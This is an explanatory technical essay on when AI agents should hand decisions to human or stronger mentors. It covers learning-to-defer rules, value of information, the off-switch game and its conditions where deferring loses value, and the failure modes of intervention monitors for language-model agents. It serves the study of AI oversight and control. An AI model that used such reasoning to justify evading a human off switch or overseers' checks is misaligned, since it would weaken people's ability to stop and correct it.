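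For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues used the class of shallow decision trees, which make predictions from at most three successive questions about the inputs. This produced seven groups of patients. The doctors' decisions were still related to the outcomes within groups, but adding them to the predictions only lowered the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 in the 724 patients held back for testing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

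Even so, asking the doctors selectively could be worthwhile. One policy leaves the decision to doctors for just one group of patients, where their judgement seemed to add the most, and automates 86% of all decisions. It admits 53.6% of the patients without an adverse outcome, compared with 77.0% for the doctors. Its sensitivity is 97.4%, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect, so a hospital might well reject it. The figures may also make the policy look slightly better than it is, because over 2,000 policies were compared on the same 724 patients used for the reported results.

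The grouping method shows that the doctors add something that shallow trees miss. Only the comparison of patients with identical inputs can show whether the doctors have observed more or used the same inputs better.

### Radiologists who see the same image

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the grouping method to chest X-rays, where the experts had no observations that the algorithms lacked. Three radiologists and eight algorithms from a public competition checked the same 500 images for signs of a partly or completely collapsed lung, and the two groups performed about equally well overall.

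But for 148 of the patients, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms said that the lung had collapsed. The radiologists disagreed with them about some of these patients and were often right. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients whose lungs were normal, while still identifying 84.0% of the collapsed lungs. The paper measures performance by the correlation between a judgement and the truth. Each algorithm had a correlation of zero in this group because it gave every patient the same answer, and all three radiologists did better.

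A deference rule has to weigh losses, which correlation doesn't measure. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. The algorithms therefore made 42 errors, all false alarms. Two of the radiologists made 41 errors each, and the third made 51. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, passing these patients to a radiologist gains almost nothing and may do harm. Asking all three would be worthwhile only if false alarms were considerably worse than missed cases.

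The comparison may also favour radiologists, because the correct answer for each image was the majority view of five other radiologists, who may share the same habits. However, Alur and colleagues point out that radiologists in practice may also be able to see the patient, and they regard their result as a lower bound on what such experts can add.

In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the best set of human guessers 67.3%. Yet even among groups that the algorithm scored similarly, human guesses were related to whether the group had escaped. Here the people had more information than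 the algorithm, because they saw the whole photograph.

### Judges who override a risk score

A mentor's extra information can also make decisions worse, as research on bail shows. Judges in many US courts see a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear or commit a new crime if released before trial, and a recommendation to release or detain. They also see the defendant and hear things that aren't in the score's data, and they can override the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies whether these overrides improved decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Earlier research it cites, including a 2018 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, had found that such algorithms can substantially outperform judges working alone.

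A fair comparison is difficult because some judges are more lenient than others, and a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges released.

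Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Only 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did worse. Nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. The results were similar under other definitions of misconduct and other ways of estimating the missing outcomes.

The better judges used the data they share with the algorithm in much the same way as the other judges, so that data doesn't seem to explain their success. To examine the role of the judges' private information, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicts the judges' decisions from the shared data, which makes it roughly a copy of the judge without the private information. The better judges outperformed their copies, which suggests that what they saw and heard in court helped them. The other judges did worse than their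 copies, so they would have made better decisions without that information.

Some of the misleading information came from other cases. After hearing about a different defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain people with low risk scores. This did not detectably reduce misconduct at a given release rate. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money problems. This evidence about causes is only suggestive, as the paper acknowledges.

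For an ideal reasoner, a free observation never raises the expected loss, because the reasoner can always ignore it. Most of these judges evidently couldn't ignore what they had seen. An agent that assumed its mentor made ideal use of private information would overestimate the value of deferring, possibly by enough to judge it beneficial when it is harmful. The agent also needs to know which judge would take the case. Angelova and colleagues likewise conclude that no single policy for human oversight will suit judges with such different abilities.

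The study doesn't directly measure the effect of a deference rule. The judges chose when to override, whereas a rule would determine which cases go to them, and that selection might be better. Results from other professions are also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

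### Unclear instructions

When an agent doesn't know what someone wants, that person is usually the best one to ask. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for "the dollar exchange rate", and the chatbot has reliable rates for both US and Australian dollars. It has learned from many such requests that 70% of users mean the US dollar and 30% the Australian one. Its uncertainty about which rate to give is 0.881 bits, the same as for the patient in case A. Further training on similar requests would only confirm the percentages, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric under the entropy split, even though the user could remove it by saying which dollar they mean.

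Kirchhof and colleagues call this *underspecification* and express it in a formula. If x is the conversation so far, t the task the user has in mind and y the response, then

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt.

The first factor in the integral describes how the system would respond if the task were known, and the second is its uncertainty about the task. Training can improve the first without limit, but it can't reveal which of several tasks a user has in mind if the user's words fit all of them. The paper treats this uncertainty as neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic.

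They also describe cases in which the task is clear but the user leaves out a necessary detail. For example, a user might ask when the first Harry Potter film was released without naming a country, though the date depends on the country. Such gaps are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

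Systems don't always detect ambiguity. In tests that Kirchhof and colleagues report, the best model recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and human raters found 53% of its follow-up questions helpful. That model was GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k. Far stronger models have since replaced it, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they do show that a model can write fluent answers without reliably detecting when a question needs clarification first.

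A clarifying question differs from deferring because the agent still makes the decision once it has the answer. This avoids the main problem with the judges, who had to weigh the extra information themselves. The user of the currency chatbot supplies one fact that they are the authority on, and the chatbot looks up the rate. However, Kirchhof and colleagues note that users lose interest if a system asks too many questions, and that a system trained on past conversations may ask for information it already has. But a system that never asks has to cover every possibility in a long, vague answer or assume one of them without telling the user.

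Programs that carry out long tasks have more occasions to ask questions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, survey methods for language models that plan, use tools and work through many steps. Some of the uncertainty in such tasks comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings, and they argue that examining the model, however closely, cannot estimate it. They also argue that the focus at each step should be on whether acting differently now would change the outcome, rather than on the chance of the whole task failing. On this view, an agent can skip a question whose answer would leave the rest of the task unchanged, even if it is very unsure of the answer.

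Asking also achieves nothing if the other person doesn't have the answer. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that users can usually explain what they want but may not know the missing details. Suppose the user wanted the exchange rate to pay an invoice that only says "dollars". The seller would know which dollars were meant, but the user has no idea. Asking the user would take up their time and leave the chatbot's uncertainty at 0.881 bits.

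## Deferring by comparing two expected losses

An agent can't learn how well the mentor would do by measuring its own uncertainty, however carefully it does so. The oldest rule for handing over cases omits the mentor, and later researchers corrected it by adding one term for the mentor.

### Chow's rule

The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. As Lin and colleagues state it, a classifier assigns a probability to each possible label y for an input x. A wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and the classifier may also abstain at a fixed cost c. It should abstain when

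maxᵧ P(y | x) < 1 − c.

The left side is the probability that the best label is right. The classifier therefore abstains when its chance of error, which is also its expected loss, exceeds c. With two labels, that chance is never above one half, so the classifier never abstains if c is higher than one half.

The same reasoning works for any losses. Abstaining costs c whatever happens, and deciding costs the expected loss of the best action, so the agent should abstain when

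minₐ E[ℓ(a, Y)] > c,

where ℓ(a, Y) is the loss from action a when the outcome is Y. The medical agent's best action is to treat, with an expected loss of 0.30. It passes on both patients if c is below 0.30 and decides both cases itself if c is higher. Only the predictive distribution enters the formula, so it makes no difference how much of the uncertainty is noise.

Assigning a fixed loss to abstaining is reasonable if no further decision is needed. But when the agent defers on a patient, someone else still has to decide, and the true loss from deferring depends on who that is.

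### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, added the mentor's decision to the calculation and called the result *learning to defer*. Let r be 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it decides. The loss on a case is then

(1 − r) · ℓ(agent's decision, Y) + r · [ℓ(mentor's decision, Y) + c],

where c is now only the fee.

Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is a special case. If the mentor's loss is always α, the square bracket is always α + c, which replaces Chow's fixed cost. For example, a mentor who never makes a mistake has α = 0.

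A real mentor's accuracy varies from case to case. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that looks for melanoma and is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should decide those cases itself, even though its uncertainty alone would favour passing them on. It should also pass on more of the cases that the doctor knows well, including some it is fairly confident about.

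Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule. Each case contributes its own term to the average loss, so choosing the cheaper option for every input separately minimises the whole. The agent should defer when

E[ℓ(agent's decision, Y) | x] > E[ℓ(mentor's decision, Y) | x] + c.

The aleatoric-epistemic split appears on neither side of the comparison. The left side is Chow's expected loss, which is computed from the predictive distribution. The right side is the mentor's average loss over all the cases in which the agent sees x, whatever the mentor notices in each. An agent can use this average without knowing what the mentor looks at.

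Mozannar and Sontag also show how to train such an agent by treating "defer" as one more label. Training raises the score of each example's true label, and also the score of "defer" if the mentor got that example right. Let q be the probability that the mentor is right on input x. With unlimited data, each ordinary label y ends up with the score P(y | x) / (1 + q), and "defer" with q / (1 + q). The agent picks the option with the highest score, so it defers when the mentor is more likely to be right than the agent's best label is.

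Suppose the medical agent only had to predict whether the patient will react, with a loss of 1 for every error. In case B, the rate mentor would predict no reaction if the rate is 0 and a reaction if it is 60%, so it would be right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The scores are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for "no reaction", 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 for "reaction" and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for "defer". In case A, the same mentor would be right 70% of the time, as often as the agent, so "defer" would only tie with "no reaction".

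The mentor also affects what the agent should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with a large group and a small group of cases, and an agent that can only separate labels with a straight boundary. Trained alone, the agent tries to fit both groups and probably fits neither. If the mentor classifies the large group perfectly, the agent does better to learn only the small group and defer on the large one. An agent with a richer model class wouldn't face this trade-off.

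### The gains from the two mentors

The *gain from deferring* is the agent's expected loss minus the mentor's, before the fee. In case A the rate mentor knows only the 30% rate, as the agent does, so it also treats, with an expected loss of 0.30. In case B the rate mentor treats if the rate is 0, for a loss of 0, and withholds if it is 60%, for a loss of 0.4, which averages to 0.20. The bedside mentor's expected loss is 0.12 in case A, as before, and also in case B, because the chance of a reaction is the same.

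| | Rate mentor | Bedside mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 | 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18 |
| Case B | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18 |

With a fee of 0.05, the agent should defer in every cell except the one with a gain of zero. Comparing the two expected losses gives the correct decision in all four cells.

The agent's own expected loss is 0.30 throughout the table, so a rule that depends only on that loss gives the same decision in all four cells. Chow's rule can still work for the bedside mentor, whose expected loss is the same for both patients. A designer who sets the fixed cost to 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 gets the right decision in both of those cells. No fixed cost works for the rate mentor, because it would have to be at least 0.30 to keep the agent from deferring in case A and below 0.30 to make it defer in case B.

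An agent that defers only on epistemic uncertainty hands over case B and keeps case A. That is right with the rate mentor, since deferring to that mentor gains 0 in case A and 0.10 in case B, the same as the agent's expected regret in each case. But with the bedside mentor, the agent expects to lose 0.30 by keeping case A, while deferring would reduce its expected loss to 0.17, including the fee.

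If the four cells were equally common, the average loss, including fees, would be 0.30 for an agent that never defers, 0.255 for one that defers on epistemic uncertainty, 0.235 for one that always defers, and 0.2225 for one that compares the two losses. The epistemic rule would therefore do worse than always deferring. This order depends on the low fee and on how often the bedside mentor is on call, and a designer with only rate mentors would have no reason to object to the epistemic rule.

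Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, reach the same comparison by an unusual route. They take the distribution of inputs and shift it towards inputs on which the agent does well, with a penalty for moving far from the original. They then do the same for the mentor. The agent defers on inputs that are relatively more common in the mentor's shifted distribution than in its own. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, then the ratio of the agent's distribution to the mentor's is proportional to

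exp(−[L_agent(x) − L_mentor(x)] / γ),

where L is the expected loss on input x and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio falls as the gain rises, so a threshold on one is a threshold on the other.

Soen and colleagues remark that the probabilities of the labels given the input express only aleatoric uncertainty, which is not enough to decide whether to defer. Ambiguous labels are a reason to defer when the ambiguity gives the mentor an advantage. Soen and colleagues use the name "Chow's rule" for the comparison of two losses, whereas other writers use it for the rule with a fixed cost.

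### The value of information

The gains in the table are instances of an older quantity. The *value of information* is the expected fall in loss from learning something before choosing. If S is what the chooser would learn, it is

minₐ E[ℓ(a, Y)] − E[ minₐ E[ℓ(a, Y) | S] ].

This has the same form as Bickford Smith and colleagues' expected uncertainty reduction, with S as the new observation. S is the reaction rate for the rate mentor and the sign for the bedside mentor. The gain from deferring equals the value of information when the mentor has the same losses as the agent, knows S and everything the agent knows, and makes the best use of that knowledge.

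The value of information is never negative, and it is zero if nothing S could reveal would change the choice. Suppose the reaction rate were 0 with probability 0.2 and 37.5% with probability 0.8. The agent's predictive probability would again be 0.30, and by the entropy split 0.118 bits of its uncertainty would be epistemic. But both rates are below 40%, so treating would be the better choice either way, and the rate mentor's information would have no value.

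Lin and colleagues describe a method by Deng and colleagues that picks the clarifying question with the largest expected information gain about what the user wants, and asks it only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking. Like other rules that measure information in bits, this method can lead an agent to ask a question whose answer teaches it a lot but doesn't change its choice. Measuring the gain by how much the answer reduces expected loss avoids this, provided the designer can assign a loss to each outcome.

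The same calculation gives an upper limit on any mentor's gain. Someone who knew the outcome in advance would have an expected loss of 0.12, and nobody can do better. By the agent's own probabilities, the limit is therefore 0.18, and a higher fee rules out deferring to any mentor. The bedside mentor's gain equals this limit for both patients.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI safety paper, uses the same arithmetic to explain why a machine might let a person stop it. In its model, a robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

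A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting has an expected utility of E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human, the robot can get the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to defer is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative.

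The medical agent fits the model if U is the benefit of treating over withholding. U is then 0.4 for a patient who won't react and 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for one who will. E[U] is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10, and E[max(U, 0)] is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The incentive is the difference, 0.18, which equals the bedside mentor's gain. The incentive is the same for both patients because the formula depends only on the overall distribution of U.

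Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent planning alone can replace its uncertainty about U, the value of its actions, with an average and behave exactly as before. This holds only if the agent cannot learn more. An off switch held by someone who knows U gives the agent a way to learn more, so the spread of U then matters.

A mentor may know less than U. If S is what the mentor knows, the incentive becomes

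E[max(E[U | S], 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

as long as the mentor also knows whatever the agent does. For the rate mentor in case B, the expected benefit of treating is 0.4 if the rate is 0 and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 if it is 60%. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the incentive is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, as in the table.

The incentive can be negative even when the mentor is perfectly rational, if the agent knows something the mentor doesn't. Suppose a laboratory result in the record indicates that a patient has a 10% chance of a reaction, but the mentor can't open the record and relies on a ward average of 50%. The agent would treat the patient, with an expected loss of 0.10. The mentor would withhold treatment, with an expected loss of 0.40. Deferring therefore increases the expected loss by 0.30, before the fee, unless the agent also gives the mentor the laboratory result.

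Mentors also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They model a fallible human as someone who lets the action go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

When β is close to 0, the human almost always chooses correctly, and as β grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. Errors are most likely when little is at stake. With the medical agent's numbers, this formula gives an incentive of 0.138 at β = 0.2, 0.052 at β = 0.5 and 0.004 at β = 1. Deferring at β = 0.5 is therefore barely worth the fee of 0.05. For a mentor who tosses a coin, the incentive is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the agent should decide for itself even without a fee.

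### Risk of failure and gain from intervening

Language-model agents raise the question of whether to defer many times within a task. A common safeguard applies Chow's rule at every step. A monitor estimates the probability that the run will fail and triggers an intervention, such as a handover to a stronger model, when the estimate passes a threshold.

Lin and colleagues call the gain from deferring the *intervention advantage*, and define it as the expected utility of the task if somebody intervenes now minus its expected utility if the agent continues. They note that a threshold on risk is optimal only if the advantage always rises with risk, as it does when the only alternative to continuing has a fixed payoff. Two runs with the same risk of failure may differ greatly in how easy they are to rescue. For example, sending an email to the wrong person may be harder to reverse than opening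 the wrong file.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out chores through text commands, because it can be replayed exactly. They restored a run to an intermediate point and tried every available option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. This shows what each option would have achieved in the same situation, which can't be seen in an ordinary log.

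A high estimated risk of failure was a poor guide to the right response. Where the estimate was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The failure scores of the two groups overlapped, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating the agent's confidence score to match the observed frequencies cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions based on it, because the cases stayed in the same order.

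Zhang and colleagues then kept the input features and learning method fixed and changed only what the monitor learned to predict. They scored each version by how far, on average, its choices fell short of the best option in hindsight. Success was worth 1 and failure −1, minus costs. A monitor trained to predict failure fell short by 0.513. One trained on the utility of letting the agent continue, which corresponds to the agent's own expected loss, did little better at 0.451. One trained on the utilities of both continuing and handing over fell short by only 0.069.

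These comparisons used an ideal expert, but the advantage also held in a more realistic test. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, a controller trained on the outcomes of the different options handed over 35% of runs and succeeded in 45% of all runs. Threshold rules on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. Handing over every run succeeded in 40%, so part of the controller's advantage came from not handing over runs that were going well.

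The benefit depends on the mentor being able to rescue some risky cases but not others. Training on both outcomes made little difference on two benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer. The agents in all these experiments were small open models. Even in the 300-task test, the better controller's net utility was only 0.03 above what the agent would have got by quitting every task at the start, so it was hard to do well in this setting.

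### Accurate warnings that did harm

An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict when an agent would fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic gave a failing run a higher probability of failure than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the predicted probability exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's input.

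They tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several documents), GAIA (general assistant tasks) and ALFWorld. The table's last column covers four variants, which combine the two interventions with calibrated and uncalibrated versions of the critic.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
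| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant did better than leaving the agent alone, and one agent's success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, even the best of six critic thresholds left success about 3 points below the baseline. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on its way to a correct answer.

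Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a short calculation. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). This is the average gain from deferring when a failed task has a loss of 1. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so that intervention should help if more than 82% of tasks fail. About 89% did, which implies an improvement of roughly 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best variant gained 2.8 points.

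Even a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that were going to fail, would have added just 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA, depending on the agent. Most failing runs still failed because the same agent carried on after the intervention, with an action undone or a warning but no new knowledge. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about handing a case to a better-informed person. It shows that a designer can predict very accurately when an agent will fail and still do harm by acting on the prediction.

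Statistical guarantees for monitors have the same gap. *Learn then Bet* (2026) develops rules for interrupting agents with guaranteed limits on false interventions and on detection, but leaves the effect of the intervention to the application.

### Finding out the mentor's expected loss

Comparing two expected losses requires an estimate of how well the mentor would do, which the agent may not have. Chow's rule is easier to apply in practice because it uses only the agent's own probabilities and a fixed loss for deferring. But fixing that loss assumes that the mentor does equally well on every case.

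Past cases can supply a better estimate. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs records of the input, the mentor's decision and the true outcome. A hospital that has kept its doctors' decisions and the results could calculate the doctors' average loss on each kind of record. It is enough for the agent to know that the bedside mentor's patients do better than their records would suggest, even if it doesn't know that the mentor looks for a sign, or what the sign is.

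Madras and colleagues add that the decisions needn't come from the particular mentor on duty, since people tend to share strengths and weaknesses. That makes data easier to collect, but relying on this similarity is risky. An average over all the bail judges, for example, would hide the 10% whose overrides beat the algorithm.

Past decisions help least with unfamiliar cases. In case B the record is of a new kind, so the agent has no earlier decisions on similar records and has to judge from how the mentor has handled other novelties. Outcomes can also be missing. If a doctor withholds the drug from a patient, the hospital never learns whether the patient would have reacted to it.

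Where a task can be replayed, designers can get the missing outcomes by running both options from the same point, as Zhang and colleagues did. Collecting both took about twice the resources of letting the agent continue. In a separate test with four options, a quarter of the extra runs preserved 92% of the benefit. A hospital can't both treat a patient and withhold treatment, but it could pass a random share of similar cases to the mentor and compare the results. Vasudev and colleagues' pilot is a less resource-intensive version for software agents. It measures only the average effect, which is enough to decide whether to switch an intervention on but not which cases to use it for. They also expect estimates from one kind of task to transfer poorly to another.

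An agent with no such data can still average over the mentors it might get. Suppose it doesn't know who is on call and assigns probability q to the bedside mentor and 1 − q to the rate mentor. In case A the expected gain from deferring is 0.18q, which exceeds the fee of 0.05 only if q is above about 28%. In case B the gain is at least 0.10 with either mentor, so the agent should defer whatever q is.

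## Deferring on epistemic uncertainty alone

An agent with no records of its mentor's past decisions can still estimate its expected regret, which is how much it expects to lose by not knowing the right model. Like the expected loss in Chow's rule, expected regret depends only on the agent's own probabilities, but it differs between case A and case B, while the expected loss is the same in both. A designer might therefore have the agent use expected regret alone to decide when to defer, and a theorem seems to justify this.

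### Regret in place of loss

In the usual reject option, a predictor pays its loss if it answers and a fixed cost if it abstains. Franc and Paplham change what it pays for answering. Let θ be the true parameter, h(x, θ) the best prediction that someone who knows θ can make from the input x, and d the predictor's own answer. The predictor pays

ℓ(d, Y) − ℓ(h(x, θ), Y) if it answers, and δ if it abstains.

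It no longer pays for errors that the best predictor would make too. Since it doesn't know θ, it averages over its probabilities for θ and Y. As before, the expected loss T of its best answer is the sum of the aleatoric part A, which is the expected loss of h(x, θ), and the expected regret E:

T = A + E.

The theorem is that the optimal predictor abstains when E > δ and otherwise gives the same answer as an ordinary Bayesian predictor.

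Because the subtracted term doesn't depend on d, the answer with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest expected regret. The expected penalty is E for giving that answer and δ for abstaining, so the best policy is to choose the option with the smaller expected penalty for each input.

For the two patients, this split is in the same units as the fee. Case A has A = 0.30 and E = 0. Case B has A = 0.20, which is the rate mentor's expected loss, and E = 0.10. With δ = 0.05, the agent keeps case A and defers on case B.

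Measuring regret by the loss of the actual decision also avoids some pointless requests for help. Paplhám and colleagues give the example of an image that shows a cat with probability 0.9, while the model puts the probability at 0.55. The model's regret is 0.29 nats under the logarithmic penalty, but zero if it only has to name the animal, because it already answers "cat". A designer who measured regret in nats might send this image to a person whose answer would be no better.

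### A line learned from ten examples

In Franc and Paplham's main example, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the outcomes scatter around the line 0.5x + 1 with variance

v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)².

The predictor is given the noise variance v(x) but learns the line from ten examples. Its loss is squared error, so A is v(x) and E is the variance of its estimate of the line's height at x. Franc and Paplham compare a predictor that abstains when T exceeds 2 with one that abstains when E exceeds 1.

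The noise variance alone is above 2 wherever x is greater than −1.11. A predictor that uses T therefore abstains on at least 87% of inputs, including those in the middle of the distribution, where it has the most data. At x = 0 the noise variance is 2.66, but the line's height estimated from ten examples has a variance of only roughly 2.66/10 = 0.27, so a predictor that uses E answers. It abstains further out, where it has few examples and an error in the slope changes the prediction more.

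This seems a sensible way to use a mentor whose only advantage is knowing the line better. At x = 0, even someone who knew the line exactly would have an expected squared error of 2.66, against about 2.93 for the predictor. Deferring there would reduce the expected error by at most about 0.27, which is much less than the fee of 1.

Franc and Paplham also ran a simulation with a cubic curve, averaging the results over 3,000 trials. They measured each predictor's regret on the inputs it accepted, across all thresholds. Abstaining based on E gave the lowest regret for every training set size. With little data, E makes up most of T, so the two rules performed almost equally well. With more data, the rule based on T increasingly ranked inputs by noise. The simulation confirms the theorem but provides little evidence about deferring, because it scores predictors by regret and doesn't model what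 happens to the inputs they reject.

### Copying a demonstrator

Research on imitation learning, in which an agent tries to act as its mentor (the *demonstrator*) would, offers another argument for ignoring noise. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its demonstrator and can let the demonstrator choose the action at any step. The agent has a set of models of the demonstrator, each of which gives the probability of every possible action in each situation. It updates its confidence in these models whenever the demonstrator acts.

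At each step, the agent ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. If the kept models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent defers with the remaining probability.

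Suppose the agent has two models left. One predicts that the demonstrator treats 70% of patients with a certain record, and the other predicts 30%. The lowest probability from either model is 0.3 for treating and 0.3 for withholding. These add up to 0.6, so the agent defers with the remaining probability of 0.4. If both models predict 50%, the lowest probabilities add up to 1, and the agent never defers. An agent that averaged two equally likely models would predict 50% in both cases, just as averaging made the two patients look alike.

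Once the agent knows how often the demonstrator takes each action, the demonstrator's randomness gives it no reason to ask. The agent is supposed to act so that events unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge, and it can make the random choice itself. Asking would only replace its draw with another from the same distribution.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agency. The demonstrator tells a restaurant team what each of three clients wants tonight, using four yes-or-no features such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. She varies her answers because many clients like variety. The probability of a "yes" for each client and feature is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

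In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the agent asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations clients needed. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported model assigned a probability of 0.222 to one combination of features, but another model the agent still considered plausible assigned it only 0.111. The agent therefore chose that combination with probability 0.111 and left the difference to the demonstrator.

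Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests become rare. If the agent has n actions and gave the true model a prior probability of w, the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time is at most

n α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

For the travel agency, n is 17 and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start out equally likely, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is useless as a forecast because the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The simulation is much better evidence that the agent asks sparingly. A small α strengthens a different guarantee, that the true model always stays among those the agent takes seriously with probability at least 1 − α/w. Here, the chance that the agent drops the true model is at most about five in a billion.

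Disagreement between models can also matter for safety. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses this imitator to restrain a second system, which pursues rewards but is penalised for departing from the imitator's behaviour. Suppose a model with a 0.1% probability of being correct predicts that the demonstrator always takes some drastic action, and every other model predicts that they never take it. An imitator that averages its models gives the action a probability of 0.001. The second system's penalty for taking it is then ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, which a large enough reward could outweigh. If the imitator uses the lowest probability instead, the action has a probability of 0 and the penalty is infinite. The paper describes this as a change from avoiding what the demonstrator is known never to do to following the principle "Don't do anything I might never do".

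### The mentor behind the rule

Franc and Paplham's theorem doesn't include a mentor, but it can be rearranged to describe deferring to one. If we add ℓ(h(x, θ), Y) to the predictor's loss whether it answers or abstains, the loss becomes ℓ(d, Y) for answering and ℓ(h(x, θ), Y) + δ for abstaining. The best rule stays the same because the added amount doesn't depend on what the predictor chooses. Abstaining then has the same loss as deferring, with a penalty of δ, to a mentor who knows the true parameter and sees only x.

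The epistemic rule therefore compares two expected losses, with the mentor's loss set to A. It implicitly assumes that the mentor does no better than the best predictor using the agent's own inputs. This is true of the rate mentor. It might also be true of a larger model that has learned from more records of the same kind, and a designer who defers only to such a model has a sound reason to use regret.

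The premise fails for the bedside mentor, whose expected loss in case A is 0.12, compared with the agent's 0.30. Because the agent's regret is zero, a rule that defers on epistemic uncertainty alone would have it keep this case even if the mentor's time were almost free.

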